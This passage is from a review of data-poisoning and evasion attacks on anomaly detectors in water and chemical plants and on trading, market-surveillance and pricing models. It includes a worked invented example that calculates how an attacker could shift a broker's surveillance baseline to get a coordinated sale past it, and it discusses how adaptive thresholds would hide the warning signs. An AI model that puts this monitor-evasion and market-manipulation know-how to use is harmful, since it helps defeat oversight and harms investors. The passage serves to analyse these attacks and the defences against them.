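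The same two researchers got a very different result in a paper with Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, presented at a conference in March 2021. Kravchik and colleagues tested seven of the ten SWaT attacks and succeeded with every one in at least one setting. They tried each attack with four sequence lengths, the number of successive readings that the autoencoder rebuilds at once. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations and back-gradient optimisation in 20.

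| | 2020 tests | Tests with Biggio |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded | Seven, simulated on normal recordings |
| Signals in the model | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
| Sequence length | Two readings | Two to 30 readings |
| Threshold | 0.2, or 0.1 in one follow-up test | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |
| Attacks accepted at full size | None | All seven in at least one setting |

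The attacker had much the same powers in both studies, so those don't explain the difference in results, and neither does the threshold. Sequence length doesn't explain it either, because the 2020 tests used the shortest sequences, which were easiest to poison in the later study. In 2020, adding a valve and a pump to the model stopped two attacks on the first tank's water level. The later study used the same four signals, and each of these attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples at the shortest sequence length.

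The attack data are a more likely explanation. The public recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones they replaced. In 2020, the researchers had to work backwards from each attack to find a starting signal that the detector would accept. For the later study, they tried to reconstruct the true readings but decided that this would distort the experiment. They instead applied the same kinds of manipulation to normal recordings, which gave the attacker a real signal to start from.

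The attacks in the later study were also milder. The three it dropped included the most extreme, and none that it used moved a reading by more than the full width of its normal range. A false reading could therefore be far from the true one and still lie within the normal range. The 2020 study measured SWaT attacks roughly by how far they went outside that range, so the attack sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable.

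The network and its training differed as well. The later autoencoder's final layer kept its output between −1 and 1, while its training data lay between −0.5 and 0.5. The output limit restricted how far an attacker could push it, so it probably doesn't explain why more attacks succeeded. The researchers also trained the later model to a lower error before the attack began, and started each retraining from that model. No experiment tested these differences one at a time, so the cause of the reversal remains uncertain.

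The two studies show that an attacker can poison an autoencoder that retrains on accepted data, and that the resistance found in 2020 does not extend to all such networks. Poisoning one in a working plant may still be hard, because each poisoned sample had to cover at least one full cycle of the signal, so even one required a long period of false readings. In many tests on artificial waves, the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as there was training data.

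The detector's settings also mattered a lot. To get a falsely high water level accepted, interpolation needed one poisoned sample when the autoencoder rebuilt two readings at a time, and 15 when it rebuilt 30. Another attack, in which the reported level fell gradually, succeeded at a threshold of 0.1 only with sequences of two readings. The researchers found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this dataset. The default of 0.2 was four times as high as it needed to be, which makes the successes at that setting less impressive.

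### From recordings to a plant that reacts

In a working plant, controllers respond to a false reading by opening or closing valves, which changes other readings that the detector receives. Recorded data doesn't change in this way. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extends the conference paper to deal with this problem. It first repeats the attack on recordings from two water-distribution systems, one simulated and one physical, and the attack again succeeds in most settings.

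They then used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test of control systems. The attacker falsified one sensor's readings to shut the plant down. In one attack, the sensor overstated the flow out of a vessel called the separator for almost three hours. The controllers partly closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up behind it. When the false readings stopped, the valve opened and the liquid flooded the next vessel, which triggered a safety shutdown.

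Poisoning this plant's detector was harder because each false reading also changed the plant's physical state. A badly timed one could shut the plant down before the detector had learned enough. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict whether a shutdown would follow. They used only interpolation because the back-gradient method was too erratic.

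All four attacks succeeded, using between four and 11 poisoned samples. Without poisoning, the attacks had set off between 73 and 349 alerts. After poisoning, three set off none, and the fourth set off alerts only just before the shutdown, too late to help the operators. But the attacker could rehearse on the same simulator and collect data on what caused a shutdown, which was a great advantage. Someone attacking a real plant would need a very accurate model of it.

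The same paper tested poisoning by an attacker who knows less about the detector. Using artificial waves, the researchers prepared poisoned data against one version of the autoencoder, then gave the data to versions that used different training algorithms. According to the paper's table, the poisoning worked on the original version in 16 settings. It also worked in 13 of those settings with an algorithm called Momentum and in nine with another called Adam. The paper's text counts 32 successes on the original version, which would halve the success rates for Momentum and Adam.

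Poisoned data made for short sequences usually worked on detectors that used longer ones, but rarely the other way round. In these tests the researchers added all the poisoned data at once, without requiring each sample to pass the detector first, so the attack may be harder in real use than it was in the tests.

None of the 70 attempts worked against a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a signal. The poisoning reduced that network's error on the attack by about as much as it reduced the autoencoder's, but not enough to avoid an alert. An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of network may therefore still bring the error closer to the alert threshold, and a looser threshold might have let some of these attacks through.

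### Updates that prepare a later failure

In all these attacks the baseline moves towards a target, so an operator who kept testing the detector on that target would see its error fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on availability that leaves a model's measured performance almost unchanged until it suddenly collapses.

The attack exploits the way a network responds to its next update. Suppose the model takes one small training step, of size β, on a batch of data B. Its error on separate test data V then changes by approximately

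−β × (slope of the error on V) · (slope of the error on B)

Each slope is a list of numbers, one for every weight, and the dot product is positive when the two lists point in roughly the same direction. Normally they do, so learning from B also reduces the error on V. The attacker uses a long series of small alterations to move the weights to a point where the dot product is negative. Accuracy barely changes during this preparation. An ordinary update on B (the trigger batch) then makes the model much worse.

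Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained an image classifier for 20,000 updates, then prepared it with 1,000 poisoned updates. One more update, on unaltered data, reduced its accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a poisoned update reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices calculate updates from their own data and send them to a shared model. The attacker altered the updates directly. Someone who can only supply data has less power. In the tests that altered the pictures instead, the largest drop was about 12 percentage points. Altering only the trigger batch by the same amount caused a drop of about three points. The drop was 12 points when the attacker altered every picture in each batch and six when the attacker altered one in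 ten.

The attacker's share of the training depends heavily on the period measured. In the main experiment, poisoned updates made up less than 5% of all the training but 100% of the preparatory phase. The attacker also needs to know a great deal, because the attack adjusts the data to the model's current state, as *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) points out. Pang and colleagues measured the drop after one step, so their results don't show how quickly further training on clean data would repair the model.

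Two neural networks can have the same accuracy and respond very differently to the same update, so testing a network on known examples may not reveal how the next round of training will change it. A running average doesn't have this problem, because its response to the next point depends only on where that point lies and how much weight the update rule gives it.

### Recent work on adaptive detectors

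Research on industrial detectors has not moved far beyond these experiments. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes poisoning of the detectors' training data as much less studied than evasion, and cites the papers by Kravchik and colleagues as the work on online poisoning. It adds that those papers don't fully cover the separate risk of abnormal data getting into the initial training set before the detector goes into use.

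Newer designs give poisoned data other ways to persist. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) studies a network monitor that stores old examples and trains on them again at every update, which helps it retain what it learned earlier. If an attacker corrupts one of those examples, it can influence every later update for as long as it stays in the store, whereas a sliding window would eventually discard it.

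Some systems run a separate detector for concept drift alongside the model that makes the decisions. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this arrangement in malware detection and found that attacks designed for the classifier worked differently on the drift detector. An attack that succeeds against a single network may therefore have a different effect on a system that contains it.

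## A worked example with coordinated share sales

The running-average formulas are enough to work through an attack on the broker's surveillance model introduced earlier. The model and all its numbers are invented. In each five-minute window, it measures the percentage of sell orders that come from accounts acting together. This reading is normally 5%. If a reading is more than 4 percentage points above or below the running mean, the model raises an alert and doesn't learn from that window. Otherwise the mean moves 1/500 of the way towards the new reading, which gives the model a memory of 500 windows (n = 500). A US trading day of six and a half hours has 78 windows.

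The alert line therefore starts at 9%. The attacker wants the model to pass a coordinated sale that makes up 21% of sell orders, so the mean has to rise from 5% to 17%. That is a rise of 12 points, or a displacement of 3.

Published designs have similar parts. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) compares a security's returns, volatility and public attention with their historical baselines, and it flagged 233 suspicious periods in a year of daily data on 24 securities. *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets Based on Trading Behaviors* (2011) looks for groups of accounts that trade similarly. The invented model would need to group accounts in a similar way before it could count any orders, and grouping mistakes would make its readings noisy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example starts with every honest reading at exactly 5%.

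### How far different attackers get

The attacker's share is the fraction of windows in which the attacker sets the reading, not the percentage of orders within a window. An attacker with a 20% share sets the reading in one window out of five, and the reading in the other four is 5%.

An attacker with full control sets every reading at the alert line. The first is 9%, and it raises the mean by 4/500, or 0.008 points, so the next can be 9.008%. The mean reaches 17% after 3 × 500 = 1,500 windows, or about 19 trading days, without setting off an alert. This time is a minimum, because it assumes the attacker always knows the mean. An attacker who overestimated the mean would exceed the line and set off an alert.

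Full control of a baseline seems unrealistic if it covers a whole market, but more feasible if it covers a single account. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) describes a feature that flags trades that are unusually large for an account, using a median from the previous 21 days. If that median comes from the account's own trades, whoever controls the account supplies all the data behind it. The design also measures how accounts trade together, so it doesn't depend on that feature alone.

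An attacker with a 20% share falls short because the honest readings limit the displacement to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The mean levels off near 6% and the alert line near 10%, less than halfway to the 21% the attacker needs. The mean covers 95% of the distance to its ceiling in about 1,870 windows, or 24 trading days, and continuing after that gains the attacker little. If the attacker stops, honest readings undo half of the shift in less than five days.

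The same formula stops applying to an attacker with a share of 60% once the mean passes 9%, because an honest reading of 5% is then more than 4 points away and the model rejects it. So the attack won't necessarily stall where the formula predicts, at a displacement of 1.5, with the mean at 11% and the alert line at 15%.

The attack then has two stages:

- The displacement reaches 1 after about 1,373 windows, on the 18th trading day. Honest readings slow the attack throughout this stage.
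- The remaining displacement of 2 takes 1,000 of the attacker's windows. At a share of 60%, these take about 1,667 windows to arrive, and nothing pulls the mean back.

The total is about 3,040 windows, or 39 trading days. An attacker who controls three-fifths of the windows needs only about twice as long as one who controls all of them.

This attack is easy to notice, though. In the second stage, every honest window sets off an alert because the model now treats ordinary selling as abnormally low. After 17 days without alerts, there are about 31 a day and 667 in all. Kloft and Laskov's rule, which restores an earlier baseline when the model rejects too many honest points, would stop the attack on the 18th day at almost any setting. Without such a reset, the model would go on rejecting every honest reading even if the attacker stopped during the second stage, so its mean could never recover.

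The dividing line is a share of 50%, where the ceiling equals 1. At 40%, the alert line stalls near 11.7%. Just below 50%, the outcome depends on chance if the attacker's windows arrive at random, because a few extra windows in a row can push the mean past 9%.

### What the model does with low readings

Much of this depends on the model raising alerts on unusually low readings as well as high ones, which a broker worried about coordinated selling has little reason to want. If the model raised alerts only on high readings and learned from everything else, honest windows would never set off an alert and would keep pulling the mean back. The attacker with a 60% share would then stall at an alert line of 15%, and would need a share above 75% to get the 21% sale accepted.

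The worst version would discard low readings without alerting the broker. The attacker with 60% would then succeed in the same 39 days.

### When honest readings vary

Real readings would not all be 5%. If they were spread evenly between 2% and 8%, the original model would begin to reject the lowest ones as soon as the mean passed 6%. As with the web server's requests, this weakens the pull of the honest data. Per reading submitted, that pull never exceeds a third of the attacker's push, so an attacker who supplies more than 25% of the readings eventually reaches the target.

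An attacker with a 30% share would need about 10,000 windows, or six months of trading, and one with 20% would still stall at about 10%. With a 60% share, the attack would be slightly faster than before, at about 2,780 windows, but the first false alerts would come on the third trading day instead of the 18th. Varied honest data therefore make the model easier to shift but give the broker an earlier warning.

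### Changing the memory and the threshold

A longer memory slows every attack in proportion. With n = 2,000, an attacker with full control needs 6,000 windows instead of 1,500, and one with a 60% share needs about 12,160, or 156 trading days. The ceiling for an attacker with a 20% share does not change.

The model would also adapt more slowly. If honest readings rose permanently from 5% to 8%, the mean would need about 6,000 windows (almost four months) instead of 1,500 to make 95% of the adjustment.

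The threshold has a stronger effect, because tightening it makes each poisoned reading move the mean less and also requires the mean to get closer to 21% before the sale passes. The table keeps n at 500 and returns to honest readings of exactly 5%.

| Threshold, in points | Displacement needed | Windows needed with full control | Alert line at a share of 20% | Windows needed at a share of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
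| 2 | 7 | 3,500 | 7.5% | 6,370 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,500 | 10% | 3,040 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 833 | 12.5% | 1,930 |
| 8 | 1 | 500 | 15% | 1,370 |

At a threshold of 8 points, the attacker with 60% reaches the target before the model rejects any honest window, so the false alerts that exposed the attack at 4 points never happen. The looser threshold also speeds up the attack.

However, the broker can't keep tightening the threshold. If honest readings range from 2% to 8%, a threshold of 2 points rejects a third of them from the first day, causing 26 false alerts daily. Small samples can also cause false alerts. In a window with 100 sell orders, chance alone would give the reading a standard deviation of about 2.2 points if the orders were independent.

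Some monitors avoid this choice by setting their own threshold. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses monitors that raise the threshold a little after each alert and lower it by much less after each quiet observation, so that the alert rate settles at a chosen level. The number of alerts beyond the number expected at that rate depends only on how far the threshold has moved. So after a lasting shift in the data, the monitor raises a limited number of extra alerts and then returns to its usual rate.

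A threshold that adjusts to hold the alert rate steady would remove most of the warning in the share-sale example. Suppose the threshold starts at 4 points, rises by 0.099 points after each alert and falls by 0.001 after each quiet window, which holds the alert rate at 1%. Widening it to 8 points takes only 40 alerts beyond that 1%. With a mean of 13%, the 21% sale then passes, and honest readings of 5% are just inside the limit. By a rough calculation, the attacker with a 60% share would reach that point in about 46 trading days and cause fewer than two alerts a day, compared with 31 a day under the fixed threshold.

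### More features and an autoencoder

A real surveillance model would measure more than one feature. Suppose this one had a second feature on the same scale, and the planned sale also shifted it by 16 points. The distance from the original centre to the target would then be 22.6 points instead of 16. With the same radius of 4, full control would take about 2,330 windows instead of 1,500. But honest trading would also vary along each added feature, so the broker would probably have to widen the radius and lose part of that gain.

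Replacing the running mean with an autoencoder would make a bigger difference. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) cites work that used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect manipulation in the Thai market.

A mean can't be close to both 5% and 21%, so the attacker with a 60% share set off alerts on honest trading. An autoencoder may be able to learn the sale as an exception. Kravchik and colleagues used this in their attacks on industrial plants. When their poisoned data caused alerts on clean data, their algorithm added clean data to the training set until the alerts stopped. Each clean reading would have undone some of the attack if the target had been a running mean.

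An autoencoder can also learn which feature values tend to occur together, and this may help the broker. It might accept a reading of 21% only if price, volume and the number of active accounts looked as they did in the poisoned windows. A large sale could well affect the price in ways the earlier, smaller sales did not, so the model might still raise an alert.

How much protection this gives is uncertain, because extra signals helped in Kravchik and Shabtai's water-plant tests but not in their later study with Biggio. No physical law determines how much trading volume must rise when coordinated selling increases, so extra market features would probably constrain an attacker less than extra sensors in a plant.

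The 39-day figure would not apply to an autoencoder either. To get a new one, the broker would have to retrain the model on simulated poisoned data and measure the result.

### A trading model as the target

The same sales could also affect a trading model that predicts prices. Such a model starts to act on a pattern once it has learned it, whereas a surveillance model stops reacting.

A second invented model shows the difference. After each window with a reading above 9%, it records how much the price changes over the next five minutes, and its forecast is the average of the last 50 such changes. At first the average is zero. The model sells when the forecast is a fall of more than 0.2%, the cost of a trade. If coordinated sales push the price down by 1% after each high reading, each fall lowers the forecast by 0.02 percentage points. After 11 of these falls, the forecast is a fall of 0.22%,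 and the model begins to sell whenever there is a high reading.

| | Surveillance model | Trading model |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from repeated sales | That they are normal | That the price falls after them |
| Effect on its behaviour | It stops raising alerts | It starts selling |
| Who bears the cost of a mistake | Investors whom the manipulation harms | First of all, the model's owner |
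| What can correct it | An investigation or a later enforcement case | The next price |

The last row matters most for how long a mistake survives. A trading model gets feedback within minutes on whether the price fell, and a wrong forecast costs its owner money. To keep it wrong, an attacker has to keep producing real price falls, or rely on the model's own selling to help cause them. A surveillance model gets no such feedback when it misses something. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) notes that confirmed cases of manipulation are scarce, and treats days without one as unverified rather than clean. A surveillance model's output also has to stand up to regulatory review, so a person normally examines an alert before anyone acts on it, but this check doesn't cover cases the model missed.

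*AgenticAITA* (2026) describes a trading system that uses unusual price movements as a trigger rather than as a basis for predicting prices. The system compares the latest movement with a baseline of the last 30 one-minute observations. A large enough deviation activates a group of AI agents, which then consider a trade. Repeated large movements could make this trigger less sensitive, much as they would with a surveillance model, but the effect would fade quickly because the baseline covers only half an hour.

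The two targets can affect each other. If several firms' trading models learned to sell at the same moments, the broker's surveillance model might count their orders as coordinated, even though the firms had not agreed to anything. Suppose this raised the honest reading from 5% to 7%. The attacker with a 20% share would still raise the mean only one point above that reading, but the alert line would stop rising at 12% instead of 10%.

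## What experiments on trading and pricing models show

Most published attacks on trading models are evasion attacks, which leave the model unchanged. The exceptions are one study that poisoned a neural network's training data before the network began trading, and a few simulations in which traders or sellers adapt. None of the simulations used a neural network.

### Orders that mislead a forecast

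An exchange's order book lists the open offers to buy and sell a share. Anyone who can place an order can therefore change the input of any model that reads the book.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested adversarial attacks using recorded Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Their models used one minute of data to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. None of the models learned during the attack.

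The input was an average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares on offer at each:

average = sum of (price × shares) / total shares

Suppose the order book holds an order to buy 100 shares at $9.00 and one to sell 100 at $9.02. The average price, weighted by number of shares, is $9.01. Another order to sell 100 shares at $9.02 raises it to about $9.013, although nobody has traded.

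The researchers used the slope of each model's error to choose which orders to add. These are the results for the largest networks, which had four layers of 8,000 neurons:

| Stock | Accuracy without attack | With random orders | With chosen orders | Money needed to back the chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
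| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so these models were only slightly better than guessing to begin with, which is normal for price forecasts. The random orders did much less damage than the chosen ones, even with a budget of more than $2 million.

The attacker needs the money in the last column to place the orders but doesn't necessarily lose it. The average loss was under $1 before fees, because few orders were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. Each added share therefore moved the average more, so the attacker couldn't adjust it as precisely.

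No one could carry out this version in a live market, because the attacker would have to know the model and see the whole minute of data in advance. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also prepared a fixed pattern of orders on old Ford data and used it on new data. A pattern made for the large network changed a correct forecast to the one they wanted 36% of the time on that network, 40% on a recurrent network (which reads a sequence step by step) and 12% on a linear model. The added orders came to about 0.8% of the shares on the order book.

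The order books were recorded, so other traders could not react to the added orders. In a real market, they might have responded within the same minute and changed the pattern.

### A corrupted price feed

An attacker who controls the data feed doesn't have to trade. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) imagined a dishonest broker, or a hacker intercepting the broker's feed to its customers, who slightly alters the prices that trading programs receive.

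The researchers attacked three neural networks that used the last 25 minutes of prices to forecast whether a stock would rise or fall over the next five. The networks were correct about two-thirds of the time, and again none of them learned during the attack. The researchers prepared one small set of price changes for each pairing of network and stock, averaging about 0.02% of the share price, or about 4 cents on a $141 share. With these changes, the networks forecast a rise more than 92% of the time on average across five stocks. Without them, the networks probably forecast a rise about half the time, because the test data contained equal numbers of rises and falls. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of rise forecasts by no more than two percentage points.

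Nehemya and colleagues prepared the price changes on three days of data from January 2018 and tested them over the next six weeks. The attack's success tended to decline from week to week and was lowest in the fifth, when the market fell sharply. Concept drift can therefore make an attack outdated as well as a model. Retraining the networks might have made the attack outdated sooner, unless the new training data included the altered prices. In that case, the evasion attack would also have become a poisoning attack. The experiment tested neither possibility.

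*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) describes a later evasion attack that altered the input of N-HiTS, a forecasting network, and doubled the slope of its stock forecasts. With the altered data, the accuracy of a separate network meant to tell real inputs from altered ones fell to 57%.

### Poisoning before the model starts trading

In *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (2022), Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues poisoned a trading network, but it stopped learning before it began to trade. The network used 30 days of Google's share price to predict the price two weeks later, and bought or sold based on that prediction. The training data covered 2006 to 2014, and the test data ran to 2018.

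The researchers trained a clean network and found the 10% of training examples on which it lost the most money. They swapped the labels on those examples, from "buy" to "sell" or the reverse, and trained a new network on the altered data. In simulated trading, a profit of $2,748 became a loss of $915.

Accuracy fell only slightly, so an operator monitoring only accuracy could have missed the attack. A trading model's profit also depends on the size of the price moves it gets right or wrong, and the researchers had chosen the examples where mistakes cost the most.

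Chance may explain part of the difference between the clean network's error of 2.65 and the poisoned network's 5.8, because the experiment compared only one network of each kind. Another network that Gallagher and colleagues had trained on clean data, for their evasion tests, had an error of 4.95. They attributed the gap between the two clean networks to random starting weights.

This attacker also needs access to the stored training data. To swap a label by trading, an outsider would have to reverse the price movement, because the label records how the price moved over the following two weeks.

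### Traders who learn from false orders

A simulation by Yagemann, Chung and colleagues (2021) does include learning during an attack. They modelled a criminal who uses many hijacked brokerage accounts for layering, which means placing orders to give a false impression of supply or demand and cancelling them before they execute.

The simulated market had 65 ordinary traders. Forty-nine placed random orders around their own estimate of what the stock was worth. The other 16 started the same way but also remembered recent orders and adjusted their prices according to which ones had succeeded. The numbers and settings came from *Spoofing the limit order book*, a 2017 study of layering by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman.

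The criminal first bought shares. The hijacked accounts then placed buy orders just below the best price and kept replacing them as the market moved. Because these orders went unfilled, it looked as if buyers had to pay more, so the traders who learned from the order book raised their prices. The criminal then sold. This is a simple form of data poisoning by the definition used here, because the false orders enter the record traders use to set later prices. New orders eventually push the false ones out of that record, as in a sliding window.

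Yagemann and colleagues ran each simulation with and without the hijacked accounts, keeping everything else the same. Even with the fewest accounts they tried, about one for every 65 traders, the criminal made 2.8% in 2.5 simulated seconds. The hijacked accounts lost at most 0.18% of their cash through orders that executed by accident. Giving the hijacked accounts three times the ordinary traders' connection delay did not stop the attack.

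They then made estimates for IBM shares. The accounts would need $18,617 to supply 1.5% of an average minute's trading in March 2020. In 2016 a criminal marketplace was selling stolen accounts holding at least $5,000 for $50 each, so four would be enough. If the criminal also invested $18,617, a 2.8% return would be about $520 per attack. The researchers put the annual return from one attack per trading day at 1,022%, but 252 trading days at 2.8% each add up to about 706%.

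Even the lower figure depends on a real market, with many kinds of trader, reacting like this small one every day for a year. Each run lasted only 2.5 seconds, so the simulation also doesn't show how long the false orders affected the traders after the attack.

A second simulated market was much less profitable for the attacker. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) targeted a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference in price. This market maker didn't learn. It followed a fixed rule that moved its prices up or down depending on whether the order book held more shares to buy or to sell.

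The attacker's orders reduced the market maker's average profit to 67% of its normal level, but random orders reduced it to 71%, so careful planning added little. The attacker lost about 50,000 units of the simulation's currency on average, while the 40 ordinary investors each lost about 2,000 less than before, or 80,000 less in total.

### Steering a rival's prices

Online sellers also use algorithms that respond to one another. In 2011, two sellers' programs drove the Amazon price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. One program set its price at 1.270589 times the other's, and neither had to learn anything for the price to rise this way.

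In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) studied how a seller could deliberately attack three pricing algorithms from earlier research. The algorithms use Q-learning, which keeps a score for each possible price in each market situation and updates it from the profits earned. They had finished learning before the attack began, so their responses to any pair of prices were fixed.

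The attacker tries different prices and records how the rival responds, building a map of where each move leads. This took at most 1,753 rounds. The attacker then searches the map for the repeating sequence of prices with the highest average profit. It can aim to maximise its own profit, or it can maximise the profits of both sellers so that the rival has no reason to switch off its algorithm. Rocher and colleagues call the second strategy adversarial collusion.

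The table gives the rival's profit per round, followed by the attacker's. In the first column, a copy of the rival's algorithm replaces the attacker.

| Designer of the rival's algorithm | Two copies competing | Attacker maximises own profit | Attacker maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0 and 0.600 | 0.300 and 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0 and 0.243 | 0.091 and 0.091 |
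| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 and 0.255 |

An attacker seeking only its own profit did well against all three algorithms. Collusion with the first algorithm raised joint profit much above what two copies of that algorithm earned together. Collusion with the other two did not, because they had already learned to keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves.

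The researchers also let the rival retrain after each attack. The attacker then mapped the rival's new behaviour and attacked again. Over ten rounds, Klein's algorithm repeatedly recovered some profit by retraining and lost it in the next attack. The attacker did well against Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm for three rounds, and then both sides earned nothing. Rocher and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not be able to sustain its high profits against a rival that retrains.

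Learning therefore helped the target here, at least for a while. Like a trading model, a pricing algorithm gets quick feedback from its profits. But the attacker wasn't trying to influence what the rival learned. Rocher and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that an attacker could use online data poisoning like that of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard during training to teach the rival to always charge high prices.

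### The Black Tuesday argument

The most alarming claim about trading models is that small trades in a few stocks could crash a whole market. Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, named after the crash of 1929, argue that a state or a large company could do this without access to any investment firm's systems. They ran no experiment. Their argument depends on five premises:

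- The attacker can train a forecasting model on public data similar to what investment firms use.
- Small changes to the prices of a few stocks will make that model forecast a steep fall in a whole index, such as the Nasdaq.
- The attacker can produce those changes by trading.
- The same changes will mislead the firms' own models.
- The firms will sell, and their selling will make the forecast come true.

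The premise that firms' models learn from shared data is plausible, because past prices and economic statistics are public and any firm that forecasts prices is likely to use them. But firms keep their models secret, so Hofweber and colleagues can only infer what those models learn from. Two firms can also process the same prices very differently before feeding them to their models.

There is little direct evidence that changing a few stocks would be enough. The argument relies partly on evidence from image classifiers, some of which make mistakes when a single pixel changes. In the closest financial experiment, Gallagher and colleagues altered one of the 30 daily prices in their network's input by twice the standard deviation of the daily change. This reduced profits about half as much as altering all 30 by the average daily change. But their network forecast one stock from its own past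 prices. No one has tested whether a few small companies' prices can mislead a model of an entire index.

Producing the changes by trading is harder than Hofweber and colleagues suggest. They cite the work of Goldblum and colleagues as a sign that it should be feasible, but those tests used recorded order books. They also cite Nehemya and colleagues, who changed the data feed without changing the market itself. In Miot's simulation, where other traders did respond, the attacker's orders worked only slightly better than random ones. Hofweber and colleagues favour thinly traded stocks because their prices are cheaper to move, but the Nvidia results suggest that thin trading and a high share price can make it difficult to move an input by exactly the right amount.

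Attacks prepared for one trading model can also work on another, though the rates vary widely. When Nehemya and colleagues tested price changes prepared for one network on another, the second network forecast a rise 93% to 95% of the time. They think this was probably because the networks shared data and the code that processed it. In the tests by Goldblum and colleagues, where the models also shared data and processing, patterns transferred between different kinds of model 12% to 40% of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since the higher one includes cases where the network would have forecast a rise anyway. Neither study tested a model that an investment firm actually uses.

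The last premise has the weakest support. Firms would have to trust the forecast, act on it at about the same time and sell more than other investors wanted to buy. The models in these experiments forecast ten seconds, five minutes or two weeks ahead, and firms trading on such different timescales wouldn't necessarily sell together. False information can move a market. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's name to spread a false report of an explosion at the White House, and stocks briefly plunged. Hofweber and colleagues accept that nobody can predict whether the fall they describe would last, but they argue that it might, because the forecasts would have come true and investors would see no sign of manipulation.

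They also say that the attack doesn't have to be reliable, because the attacker can keep trying. Retrying helps if attempts fail through bad luck, such as an unrelated trade at the wrong moment, but not if one of the premises is false. Repetition could also work against the attacker if the firms' models keep learning. Every failed attempt would add an example in which the pattern appeared and no crash followed, so the models would learn to ignore the pattern. If an attempt succeeded, the models would instead learn that the pattern comes before a crash, and the attack would have poisoned them as a side effect.

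### Costs, corrections and the law

Poisoning a model by trading costs money at every step, whereas evasion has to work only once. The invented share-sale attack took at least 1,500 five-minute windows, and the attacker would have had to place real orders in each one. Even a small loss in each window could add up to a large sum.

Other traders add to the attacker's costs. If an attacker pushes a price too high, other traders can sell at that price and profit as it falls back. Gallagher and colleagues note that other investors might return a manipulated price to a level the attacker doesn't want. But this correction can be slow. In January 2021, users of the online forum WallStreetBets bought shares in GameStop, a struggling retailer, to hurt hedge funds that had bet against it. The price rose by more than 400% in a few days, and Yagemann and colleagues cite estimates that investors betting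 on a fall lost over $5 billion. Those investors may have been right about the company's value, but not all of them could afford to wait for the price to fall.

These pressures protect trading models better than surveillance models. Someone trying to shift a surveillance baseline needs the unusual orders to be recorded, even if the price recovers a minute later. Accounts under common control could trade with one another, so the group would lose little more than fees. Such trading is itself illegal, and a different surveillance rule might catch it.

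Trading halts are most relevant to the Black Tuesday argument. US exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except near the end of the day. A halt gives people time to question automated selling before it sets off more selling. It doesn't protect against an attack that moves one share price slightly for a few seconds, and it doesn't remove anything a model has already learned.

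The law is a stronger deterrent for anyone within its reach. The United States banned spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Because cancelling an order is legal, prosecutors have to prove what the trader intended, as well as find the trader. Yagemann and colleagues reviewed a decade of prosecutions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and found that most of the manipulation it detected was done by one person. When two or three people were involved, the SEC's success usually depended on finding a family or work connection between them.

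Tracing an order to the customer who placed it is difficult partly because an exchange can see only which broker sent it. In 2021, US markets were still introducing the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record of orders, to make this tracing faster.

Repetition alone doesn't guarantee quick detection. One SEC case, against Hold Brothers, involved 325,000 instances of layering. Pricing algorithms may be even harder to police, because competition law mainly targets agreements between firms. Rocher and colleagues warn that a seller who secretly steers a rival's algorithm might not be breaking the law in either the European Union or the United States.

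### No known real-world case

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a working trading or surveillance model. Yagemann and colleagues list seven SEC cases that began between 2005 and 2014. The manipulators used layering or trades designed to push a price up or down, and made money from the price moves. Some of the traders they misled may have been using models that learned from the order book, but the published summary of the cases doesn't mention any such models.

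The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Trading firms keep their models secret and have little reason to publicise a failure, and a poisoned model's losses might look like ordinary bad forecasts. A broker with a poisoned surveillance model might have no losses to notice.

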